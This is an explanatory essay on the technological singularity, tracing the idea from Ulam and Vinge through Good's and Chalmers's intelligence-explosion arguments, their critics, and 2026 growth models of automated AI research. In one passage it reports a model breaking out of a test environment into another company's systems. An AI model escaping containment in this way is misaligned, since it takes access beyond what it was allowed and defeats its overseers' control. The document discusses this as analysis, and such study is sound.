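# The technological singularity, and whether possibly biased expert forecasts are reason to prepare for it

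## What the singularity means, and the argument about preparing for it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it, because once machines can design better machines, the pace of progress no longer depends on how fast people think. Nobody knows whether this will happen. In surveys, AI researchers have long predicted human-level AI within decades, and some forecasters now expect a decisive step within a year or two. Both groups may be biased. Governments and companies therefore face the practical question of whether the forecasts are still good enough to justify preparing now. The answer depends partly on which of several meanings of "singularity" is intended.

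### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through a memorial article for John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of the conversation, and it does not mention machine intelligence.

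Both men would have known the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. For example, y = 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at x = 0. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, which is surrounded by a boundary called the event horizon. Light from inside this boundary never reaches an outside observer. Later writers drew on both the quantity that grows without limit and the boundary that nobody can see past.

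*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made superhuman intelligence central to the idea of the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematics teacher at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He named four routes to minds greater than human ones: computers that become intelligent, large networks that become intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He noted that most people think of AI first.

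Vinge expected a break with the past because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through possibilities in their heads. Vinge thought that minds able to do this at far higher speeds would leave people about as far behind as people have left the other animals. He called the result "a point where our models must be discarded". He said science-fiction writers had met this difficulty first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe.

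Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and judged that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, however, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He credited the idea of runaway machine improvement to the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

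Ray Kurzweil (2005), an inventor, brought the word to a general audience and changed its meaning again in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution inherently speeds up and that technology continues biological evolution. He estimated that the rate of major technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it ends on gives 20,460 years, while treating the doubling as continuous gives about 14,800.

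A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never reaches infinity, unlike 1/x as x approaches zero, and no point on its curve is special. Kurzweil accepted this, writing that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture." He thought the change would look like a break only to people who had not enhanced their own minds, and he expected people to merge with their technology and keep up. He uses "singularity" for a steep part of a long-running exponential trend, whereas Vinge uses it for the point after which the trend no longer helps predict what happens.

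### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, complained that people had mixed several ideas into one "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely. |
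| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind as able as a superhuman one could foresee what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Improved minds can improve the technology that improved them, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence results. |

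The core claims support one another, Yudkowsky observed, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends today's trend in computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI in order to describe the year 2099. If the strong horizon claim is true, the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind beyond human reach. If the strong explosion claim is true, the extrapolation is too slow, since machines would by then be doing the research at machine speed. (He also credited Vinge with coining the word, which overlooks Ulam.)

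A person can accept any one of the three and reject the others, at least in their strong form. Kurzweil accepted accelerating change in this way. He expected machines to redesign themselves in a feedback cycle, but he thought the cycle would continue the old trend after human brains became too slow. He found it hard to look beyond the horizon, but thought people could still make meaningful statements about life on the other side.

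A real advocate of the horizon alone is harder to find, because Vinge also expected an intelligence explosion and based his confidence largely on a steady trend in hardware. An invented case separates the ideas better. Suppose a geneticist accepts only the horizon. She expects biology to produce a few people far cleverer than anyone now alive, and believes that nobody today could predict what they would do. She expects no explosion, because she thinks each further gain will be harder to find and will take a generation to mature. She also sees most other technologies slowing down.

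Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter with Anna Salamon, provides an example of the third case. They defended the claim that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion, but declined to defend several other claims associated with the word "singularity". They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. They could not make either argument if the future after such an event were absolutely unpredictable.

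These differences matter a great deal for deciding whether to prepare. If progress followed a smooth curve, people could prepare on a schedule. An explosion might leave little time between the first clear sign and the outcome, so most preparation would have to happen before that sign. If the strong horizon claim were literally true, preparation would be pointless because nobody could tell which measures would help. Vinge did not draw that conclusion. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, though he admitted that the right push might not be clear.

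In 2026 the heads of several AI companies spoke of the singularity in the present tense. According to Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" on 20 May, Elon Musk announced its arrival on 22 July, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same on a podcast on 25 July. The scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of them had defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The same article quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave Business Insider another version of the black hole analogy, in which a person who falls in crosses the event horizon without noticing anything. In this version the horizon represents a point of no return rather than a limit on foresight.

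### Machine intelligence, and forecasts of it

The forecasts mostly concern *human-level machine intelligence*, which is a narrower idea than the singularity. It means AI that can do the tasks people do at least as well as they can. The exact definition varies between surveys. It may cover every task or only most occupations, and it sometimes requires the machine to be cheaper than people as well, so readers need a survey's wording to interpret its figures. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for roughly the same thing and, as Shivam notes, usually treat it as a milestone that could come before the singularity.

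A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. It comes in degrees. Shivam uses the term for the extreme case, where a machine improves its successor and no human directs the work. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote of a "larval version", which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code with full autonomy. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine ability that recursive self-improvement might produce. Improvements could also come slowly, or become harder to find and eventually stop.

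A *timeline forecast* is a set of probabilities for when a stated AI milestone will arrive. Newspapers tend to reduce it to a date, and the date is usually the *median arrival year*, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. A forecaster whose median is 2050 does not predict that the machines will come in 2050. She thinks it as likely as not that they will have come by then. Two invented forecasters show how much the single year can hide:

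| Chance that the milestone has happened by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 15% |
| 2040 | 20% | 35% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2075 | 85% | 60% |
| Any date at all | 98% | 75% |

Forecasters A and B have the same median arrival year. A is fairly sure that the milestone will come, and puts 30 percentage points of probability on the 2040s. B is much less sure whether or when it will come. She gives a one in four chance that it never does, but her probability for the years up to 2030 is more than seven times A's. Someone who must decide this year whether to train inspectors or fund research would find the probability for the years up to 2030, in the first row, far more useful than the median. A forecaster who puts the total chance below 50% has no median arrival year, though she may still think an early arrival quite possible.

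Older predictions rarely came in this form. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which gives a range but no probabilities within it. Modern surveys collect hundreds of probability distributions, which their organisers must combine into one before they can report a single year.

### The argument for preparing now

In its simplest form the argument has four steps:

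1. Experts give a substantial probability to human-level machine intelligence within decades.
2. Their forecasts may be biased, but they are not worthless.
3. The stakes are high, and preparation takes time.
4. So preparation should begin now.

Step 1 is a claim about what experts believe, which a survey can check. Step 2 is about how closely those beliefs follow the facts, and no survey of opinion can settle that. It requires only that the forecasts carry some information, so they may still be off by many years. Step 3 combines a claim about values with a claim about lead times, such as how long it takes to write a law or to learn how to control a new kind of system. The first two steps require only human-level machines, but the singularity is relevant to step 3 because an intelligence explosion soon after those machines arrived would raise the stakes and leave less time to respond.

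Step 4 doesn't specify what preparing means. It could mean research, testing, new law or emergency powers, and it need not mean halting AI development. Shivam reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing the most advanced AI development in case it becomes necessary.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the leading AI company Anthropic, is a recent example of an expert who may be biased. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is a lecture he gave on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He wanted the economists, bankers and policymakers there to expect significant, rapid change, and he called for foresight and restraint. He also acknowledged that he both describes what is happening in AI and helps to bring it about. His listeners had to decide how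 much to believe him, given both his knowledge of the field and his stake in it.

The rival claim is that limited money, skilled people and political attention should go to the problems AI systems already visibly cause, and that a machine that may never exist can wait. The two sides can interpret the same event differently. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Someone who expects a singularity may see this as an early sign of machines beyond human control. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whose comments The Week reprints, saw "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI and no emerging superintelligence. Such a failure calls for better security today, whether or not the forecasts for 2040 are right. Supporters of the rival claim can therefore accept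 that experts expect human-level machines within decades, and even that the experts may be right, and still reject the fourth step, because preparing for a future machine takes time away from reducing present harms.

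## The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

Supporters of the intelligence-explosion hypothesis have stated it as an argument with separate premises. A critic therefore has to say which premise is false or unsupported, which shows what evidence would settle the disagreement.

### Good's argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under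 control".

Good's argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper, most of which is about how brains, and perhaps large artificial neural networks, store and recall meaning. Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on when such a machine is built.

Good did not say how much better an "even better" machine would be, how long a machine would need to design its successor, or whether the sequence of better machines would ever reach a ceiling. Machines that improved by one part in a thousand every ten years would fit his premises, but that would be too slow to call an explosion.

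Good did suggest that an exceptional mind is not much harder to build than an ordinary one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor bargain, but thought it "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. Three years earlier, Good (1962) had guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would need only a small percentage more money to reach the level of "the baby Newton and better". If he was right, a little progress past the human level would produce a large gain in ability. But these are guesses about engineering that do not follow from the fact that designing machines is an intellectual task.

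Another gap in the argument is that Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any single person, but a large team would build it, using other people's chips, tools and published results. A machine that outdid each member of the team might still be a worse designer than the whole team. Running many copies of the machine could close this gap, if its owner could afford them.

### Chalmers's numbered version

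Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that each step stands on its own line. Chalmers, a philosopher, wrote "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his symbol for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, each of which holds only "absent defeaters":

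1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious, since most advocates spoke of decades for the whole sequence. The spans set latest dates but no earliest ones, so Prinz (2013) misread them when he took them to mean that AI++ will not come within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI by 2040, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

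A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He did not count everything that might prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. A nuclear war or a law against building such machines is a defeater. If more intelligent machines turn out to be impossible, a premise is false, and the impossibility does not count as a defeater. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

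Chalmers quotes Good's paragraph but stops just before the condition that the machine be docile. The four lines of his argument concern only whether superintelligence will exist, and he discusses separately how to control it.

### Whether machines can reach the human level

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. If engineers eventually learn to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce human behaviour, there will be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same much faster.

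Several philosophers and scientists have denied that a computer can do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm reproduces. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, and that engineers might build devices that exploit the same processes. John Searle argued instead that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Others believe that a nonphysical mind moves the brain. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this, but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

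These arguments show that AI is possible better than they show that it will come by any given date. Chalmers admits that the field has a history of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment, and that many of those predictions looked reasonable at the time. Critics can reject the explosion without disputing this premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts what is supposed to happen next.

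### Whether a method could stop there

For the second premise, Chalmers argues that engineers will produce AI by an *extendible method*, which is one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Almost every program yet written could be better in several respects, and engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because although it produces human-level intelligence, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limit, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Learning purely by imitating human work may not be extendible either, because the examples would be no better than the best work people have done.

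Chalmers replies that a method that cannot be extended would probably still help researchers find one that can. Emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large numbers, could do the searching. To defeat the premise, an opponent would have to show that every method stops at about the same level of intelligence. That could happen if people were already as intelligent as anything can be, if no gradual path led from minds like theirs to better ones, or if people could create intelligence up to exactly their own level but no higher.

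Chalmers finds none of this plausible, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently arrived at an upper bound. He adds that designers need not proceed in small steps, since they can identify a promising kind of mind that is quite different from existing ones and build it directly. His reply works well against a ceiling at exactly the human level, which would be a strange coincidence, but it doesn't show how far above that level intelligence can go. A ceiling 20% above the most intelligent human would leave the second premise true and make the third one false.

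### The proportionality thesis

The argument for the third premise relies on repeated improvement. People build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds another that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and so on. If this continues, the machines eventually pass any fixed multiple of human intelligence. Chalmers suggests 100 times the human level as a stand-in for superintelligence.

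This repetition needs a reason to expect each machine to improve on its designer by at least as large a proportion as the one before. Chalmers supplies the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and can build a machine that scores 110, which is 1.1 times their own score. The thesis implies that the best machine it can design is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best people can design, so it scores at least 121. Without the thesis, Good can conclude only that a better designer can produce something better than 110, such as a machine that scores 110.5.

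The table continues the sequence in two ways. In the middle column, every machine improves on its maker by 10%. In the right-hand column, the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Chalmers himself gives this second case as an example of how the thesis might fail.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Human makers | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
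| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With constant gains the score has no upper limit and passes 100 times the human level in generation 49, but with halving gains it never reaches 122. In both columns every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, so self-improvement at every step is not enough for an explosion.

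Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling either, because the result depends on how fast they shrink. If the second gain is half the first, the third is one third of the first, the fourth one quarter, and so on, the score again grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double.

The table also leaves out time. If every generation takes two years, the 49 generations in the middle column take 98 years, which is longer than "within decades" suggests. Suppose that each machine also thinks twice as fast as its maker. The second generation then takes one year, the third six months, and all 49 fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion* and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. It is logically independent of the growth in intelligence, so the same doubling of speed would bring the right-hand column to its ceiling of about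 121 sooner but wouldn't raise that ceiling. Physical laws would eventually stop the doubling, though Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he points out that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion. A machine that levelled off at 121 but did a year's thinking in a day would still be something new, though it would fall far short of his definition of AI++.

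### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The scores in the table assume a scale, and the choice of scale affects the result. If each score is replaced by its base-10 logarithm, the human makers score 2 instead of 100, and a machine that scored 10,000 scores 4. The same machine is a hundred times as intelligent as people on the first scale but only twice as intelligent on the second. Chalmers acknowledges this problem and answers that the argument is interesting only for scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for "far above human" to keep its usual meaning. Nobody has such a scale for minds well above the human level, so the percentages in arguments like these are illustrations.

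François Chollet, who wrote the Keras deep-learning library, makes a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argues that intelligence is always situational, and that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. If he is right, there is no single quantity for machines to increase.

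Chalmers had already given a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It first requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as the ability to write programs. People must be able to build systems that are better at it than they are, and each increase in the capacity must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Second, this capacity must be linked to another that people care about, such as the ability to do science. If both requirements are met and no defeater intervenes, the two capacities explode together.

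This answers the objection that intelligence is not one thing, but each link between one ability and another now needs its own evidence. Chalmers thinks an explosion in design ability would more plausibly bring better science than greater happiness, and he expects calculating ability to correlate with intelligence more closely than wisdom does. Correlations found among people may not hold among machines. Everything in the argument could be true even if machines wrote superb programs but were no better than people at settling disputes.

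### Whether a cleverer designer designs better machines

Chollet doubts that greater intelligence brings greater achievement even among people. In the passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, he says there is no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a large impact in a field than one with an IQ of 130. His examples are Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had an IQ of 124. Many mediocre scientists have similar scores. A post on the blog Windows on Theory, *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), agrees that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, although its author shares the worry that people may deploy technology whose behaviour they cannot predict.

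The examples are limited evidence because they come from a narrow range of scores within one species, and because a scientist's impact depends on luck, funding and colleagues as well as skill. Chalmers's argument depends on a connection between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems, and an IQ test does not measure that ability. Still, Chollet's point weakens any version of the argument that infers better design ability from greater intelligence without further support.

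Chalmers offers brief support. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to bring all sorts of breakthroughs, and so a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. Chalmers says the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

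Thorstad objects that the example confuses intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing a computer. Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and speak only of design capacity, as his own revised version allows. Thorstad thinks the example would still fail, for two reasons. The machines Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything, so the process stops after one step. And Turing's achievements are a reason to think his design capacity was far above average.

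He also objects that one case is evidence about only one point on a curve. Turing worked when computing was new and no one had yet made its easiest discoveries. A sceptic can accept that small differences between designers mattered enormously then and still expect them to matter less after many rounds of improvement.

Chalmers's partial answer is that his argument does not need the proportionality thesis to hold for every possible mind or for ever. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence (49 in the table). That is a far weaker requirement than endless growth, but one favourable case still gives little reason to expect 49 in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 95% chance of matching the previous generation's gain. If the chances are independent, the whole run has a probability of about 8%. They would not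 be independent, since whatever allowed one machine to succeed would probably help the next, so the true figure could be much higher. That figure depends on what makes the gains continue, which the Turing example does not show.

### Designers who depend on everything else

In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that self-improving systems exist but denies that they usually explode, because no system exists in isolation, and when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In his summary in Crivello, he adds that such systems tend in practice to improve along a straight line or an S-shaped curve. He regards civilisation as one such system, since it has been improving itself for a very long time. Individual brains are modules within it. On this view, a brilliant machine would be one more module, and the rest of civilisation would limit its progress.

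Thorstad notes that a bottleneck limits how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of the time it takes can be shortened and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. For example, if a company takes ten months to produce each new machine, nine for research and programming and one for building hardware, machines that did the research and programming instantly would cut the total to one month.

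This limit does lengthen each generation, but it doesn't reduce the gain from each one. The 49 generations in the middle column of the table would take almost 41 years at ten months each, and just over four years at one month each. The limit could therefore slow an explosion without preventing it, as long as later machines needed no more hardware work than earlier ones. If they needed steadily more, the generations would lengthen again. Other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of new ideas or useful experiments, could shrink the gains, and the process would then look more like the right-hand column.

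Chollet's point about civilisation also has a reply, since a machine built today could use the libraries, laboratories and programming tools that people use, and its owners could run many copies that shared their results. Solomonoff considered this possibility too, and Chalmers describes it as a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Such a population might supply some of what Chollet says a lone brain lacks, though it would still have to get its chips and electricity from the rest of the economy.

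Thorstad considers sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before any specific evidence comes in. He draws this lesson from cases where growth looked unstoppable. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if its pattern of growth continued. The United Nations projection he cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He does not rule out an intelligence explosion, but he says its supporters need strong evidence for it and have not yet produced any.

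Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. Thorstad argues against a version in which machines *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he notes that exponential growth is often too slow for this. By his figures, intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That would still be fast enough for Chalmers, whose "soon after" allows decades. Someone who expects an explosion over twenty years has less to prove than someone who expects one within a week, but both have to explain why the doubling would continue.

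### What reasoning settles and what needs measuring

Chalmers proves by mathematical induction that if each generation's gain in some capacity produces a proportionate gain in the next, for enough generations, and nothing stops people or machines from using that capacity, it will reach any given level. Thorstad's and Chollet's objections concern whether any real capacity meets those conditions, not whether the proof is valid. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't establish this, because better designers don't necessarily produce proportionately better designs.

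Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast Good's paragraph as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more ability a system gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. Put this way, the dispute is about quantities that somebody could in principle measure, such as how much gain a given amount of research effort produces, whether that gain shrinks as the work advances, and how long each round of improvement takes. Researchers would also have to find out which other abilities rise along with skill at AI research.

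One successful round would reveal very little about later rounds. In the table, both sequences begin with a 10% gain, so an observer who saw only the first machine could not tell which one was under way. The second machine would distinguish them, because its gain is 10% in one sequence and 5% in the other. Even a long run of equal gains would not rule out a smaller one next.

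## Whether AI research can speed itself up: the model and the measurements

Economists have long used a simple growth model to ask whether an industry can keep improving its technology at the same pace. In 2026 several groups of researchers applied it to AI. Good and Chalmers had left open whether each gain leads to another of the same size. With the model, researchers can try to answer that question by measuring two numbers and comparing them.

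In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the model to study software, meaning the algorithms, data and working methods behind an AI system. The colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a better AI system can contribute to the research almost at once, whereas a better chip may first need years of manufacturing and construction.

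### A growth model with two exponents

Let S stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much a company can do with a fixed stock of computers. When S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI system of a given ability. Let R stand for research effort, which is the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. In the model, software grows at this proportional rate, where k is a constant:

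growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b)

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* were 1, doubling the effort would double the growth rate. At *a* = 0.6, it raises the growth rate by only about 52%, because some of the new researchers repeat others' work or wait for others' results. The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. At *b* = 0.4, the same team improves the software about 24% more slowly after each doubling of S.

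A team of constant size therefore keeps slowing down, and a company can hold its pace only by adding researchers. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. Full automation removes the need to hire. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b), which rises as software improves if a is larger than b, that is, if the returns to research effort, r = a/b, exceed 1.

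The table gives the length of successive doublings of S in months, supposing that the first one takes a year.

| Doubling of S | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | a = b (r = 1) | a = 0.4, b = 0.6 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |
| 20th | 0.9 | 12 | 167 |
| Time for all 20 | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

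With r at 1.5, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and with r at 0.67 it takes about 15% more. Software still improves without limit in the slow case, but twenty doublings take a century. In the fast case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. No real process can do that, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress approaches computational and physical limits. An r of 1.5 therefore describes a temporary acceleration, and nobody knows how long it would last.

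The value of r shows whether successive doublings speed up or slow down, but the size of the change depends on the difference between a and b. If a were 1.5 and b were 1, r would again be 1.5, but each doubling would take 29% less time than the last instead of 13%.

Chan and colleagues also assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to improvements in software. This is safest when an improvement makes AI systems cheaper to run, because the company can then run more of them. Other improvements make systems cheaper to train, which gives the company a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues apply the assumption to these improvements too, and they call it potentially questionable.

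### What past data suggest about r

When software grows at a steady rate, the slowdown caused by b cancels the boost from extra researchers. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which fully automated research would slow down.

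Averaged over the three subfields, the central estimates are 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if these held, each doubling of software would take about 76% as long as the one before. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

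This result depends heavily on the starting figure. As an illustration, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder measure, the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019. That computation fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Starting from nine months, the same calculation gives almost three years.

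The average value of a is also surprising. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the growth rate by about 2.6, although duplicated work should keep the factor below 2. The estimate may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues warn about this kind of error, because computing power and research effort grew together over the period studied. Some software ideas also work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains otherwise. If past gains depended on growing computing power in these ways, r on a fixed stock of computers would be lower than the historical estimates.

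Other errors would make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, such as giving it better tools. They also treat a gain in ability as equivalent to adding more researchers, but one brilliant researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could. Measuring research effort by counting authors can make the estimates too high or too low. For example, if a neighbouring field also contributed ideas and was growing faster, the count would understate the growth of effort and make the estimate of r too high.

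The estimates therefore favour an r above 1, but only weakly. Economists have tested such models on research workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would involve far faster growth. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that systems as good as human experts would need about as much computing power to run as today's.

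Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. If a were 0.6, a thousandfold increase in effort would make software grow 63 times as fast, even before any feedback began. The 17-month calculation leaves out this jump because it starts from today's pace. There is good reason to doubt that the jump would be so large, because all those researchers would need computers to test their ideas.

### Computing power, data and slow work

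Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could hold back the feedback: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The exponents a and b already allow for diminishing returns, but the equation leaves out the other three.

The effect of limited computing power depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a company learns something reliable only from experiments at 1% of the scale of its largest training run. It can then run 100 experiments with the computing time of that largest run. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the largest run achieves twice as much, but the experiments have to grow in proportion, so the company can still run only 100. If small experiments of a fixed size were good enough, it could run 200.

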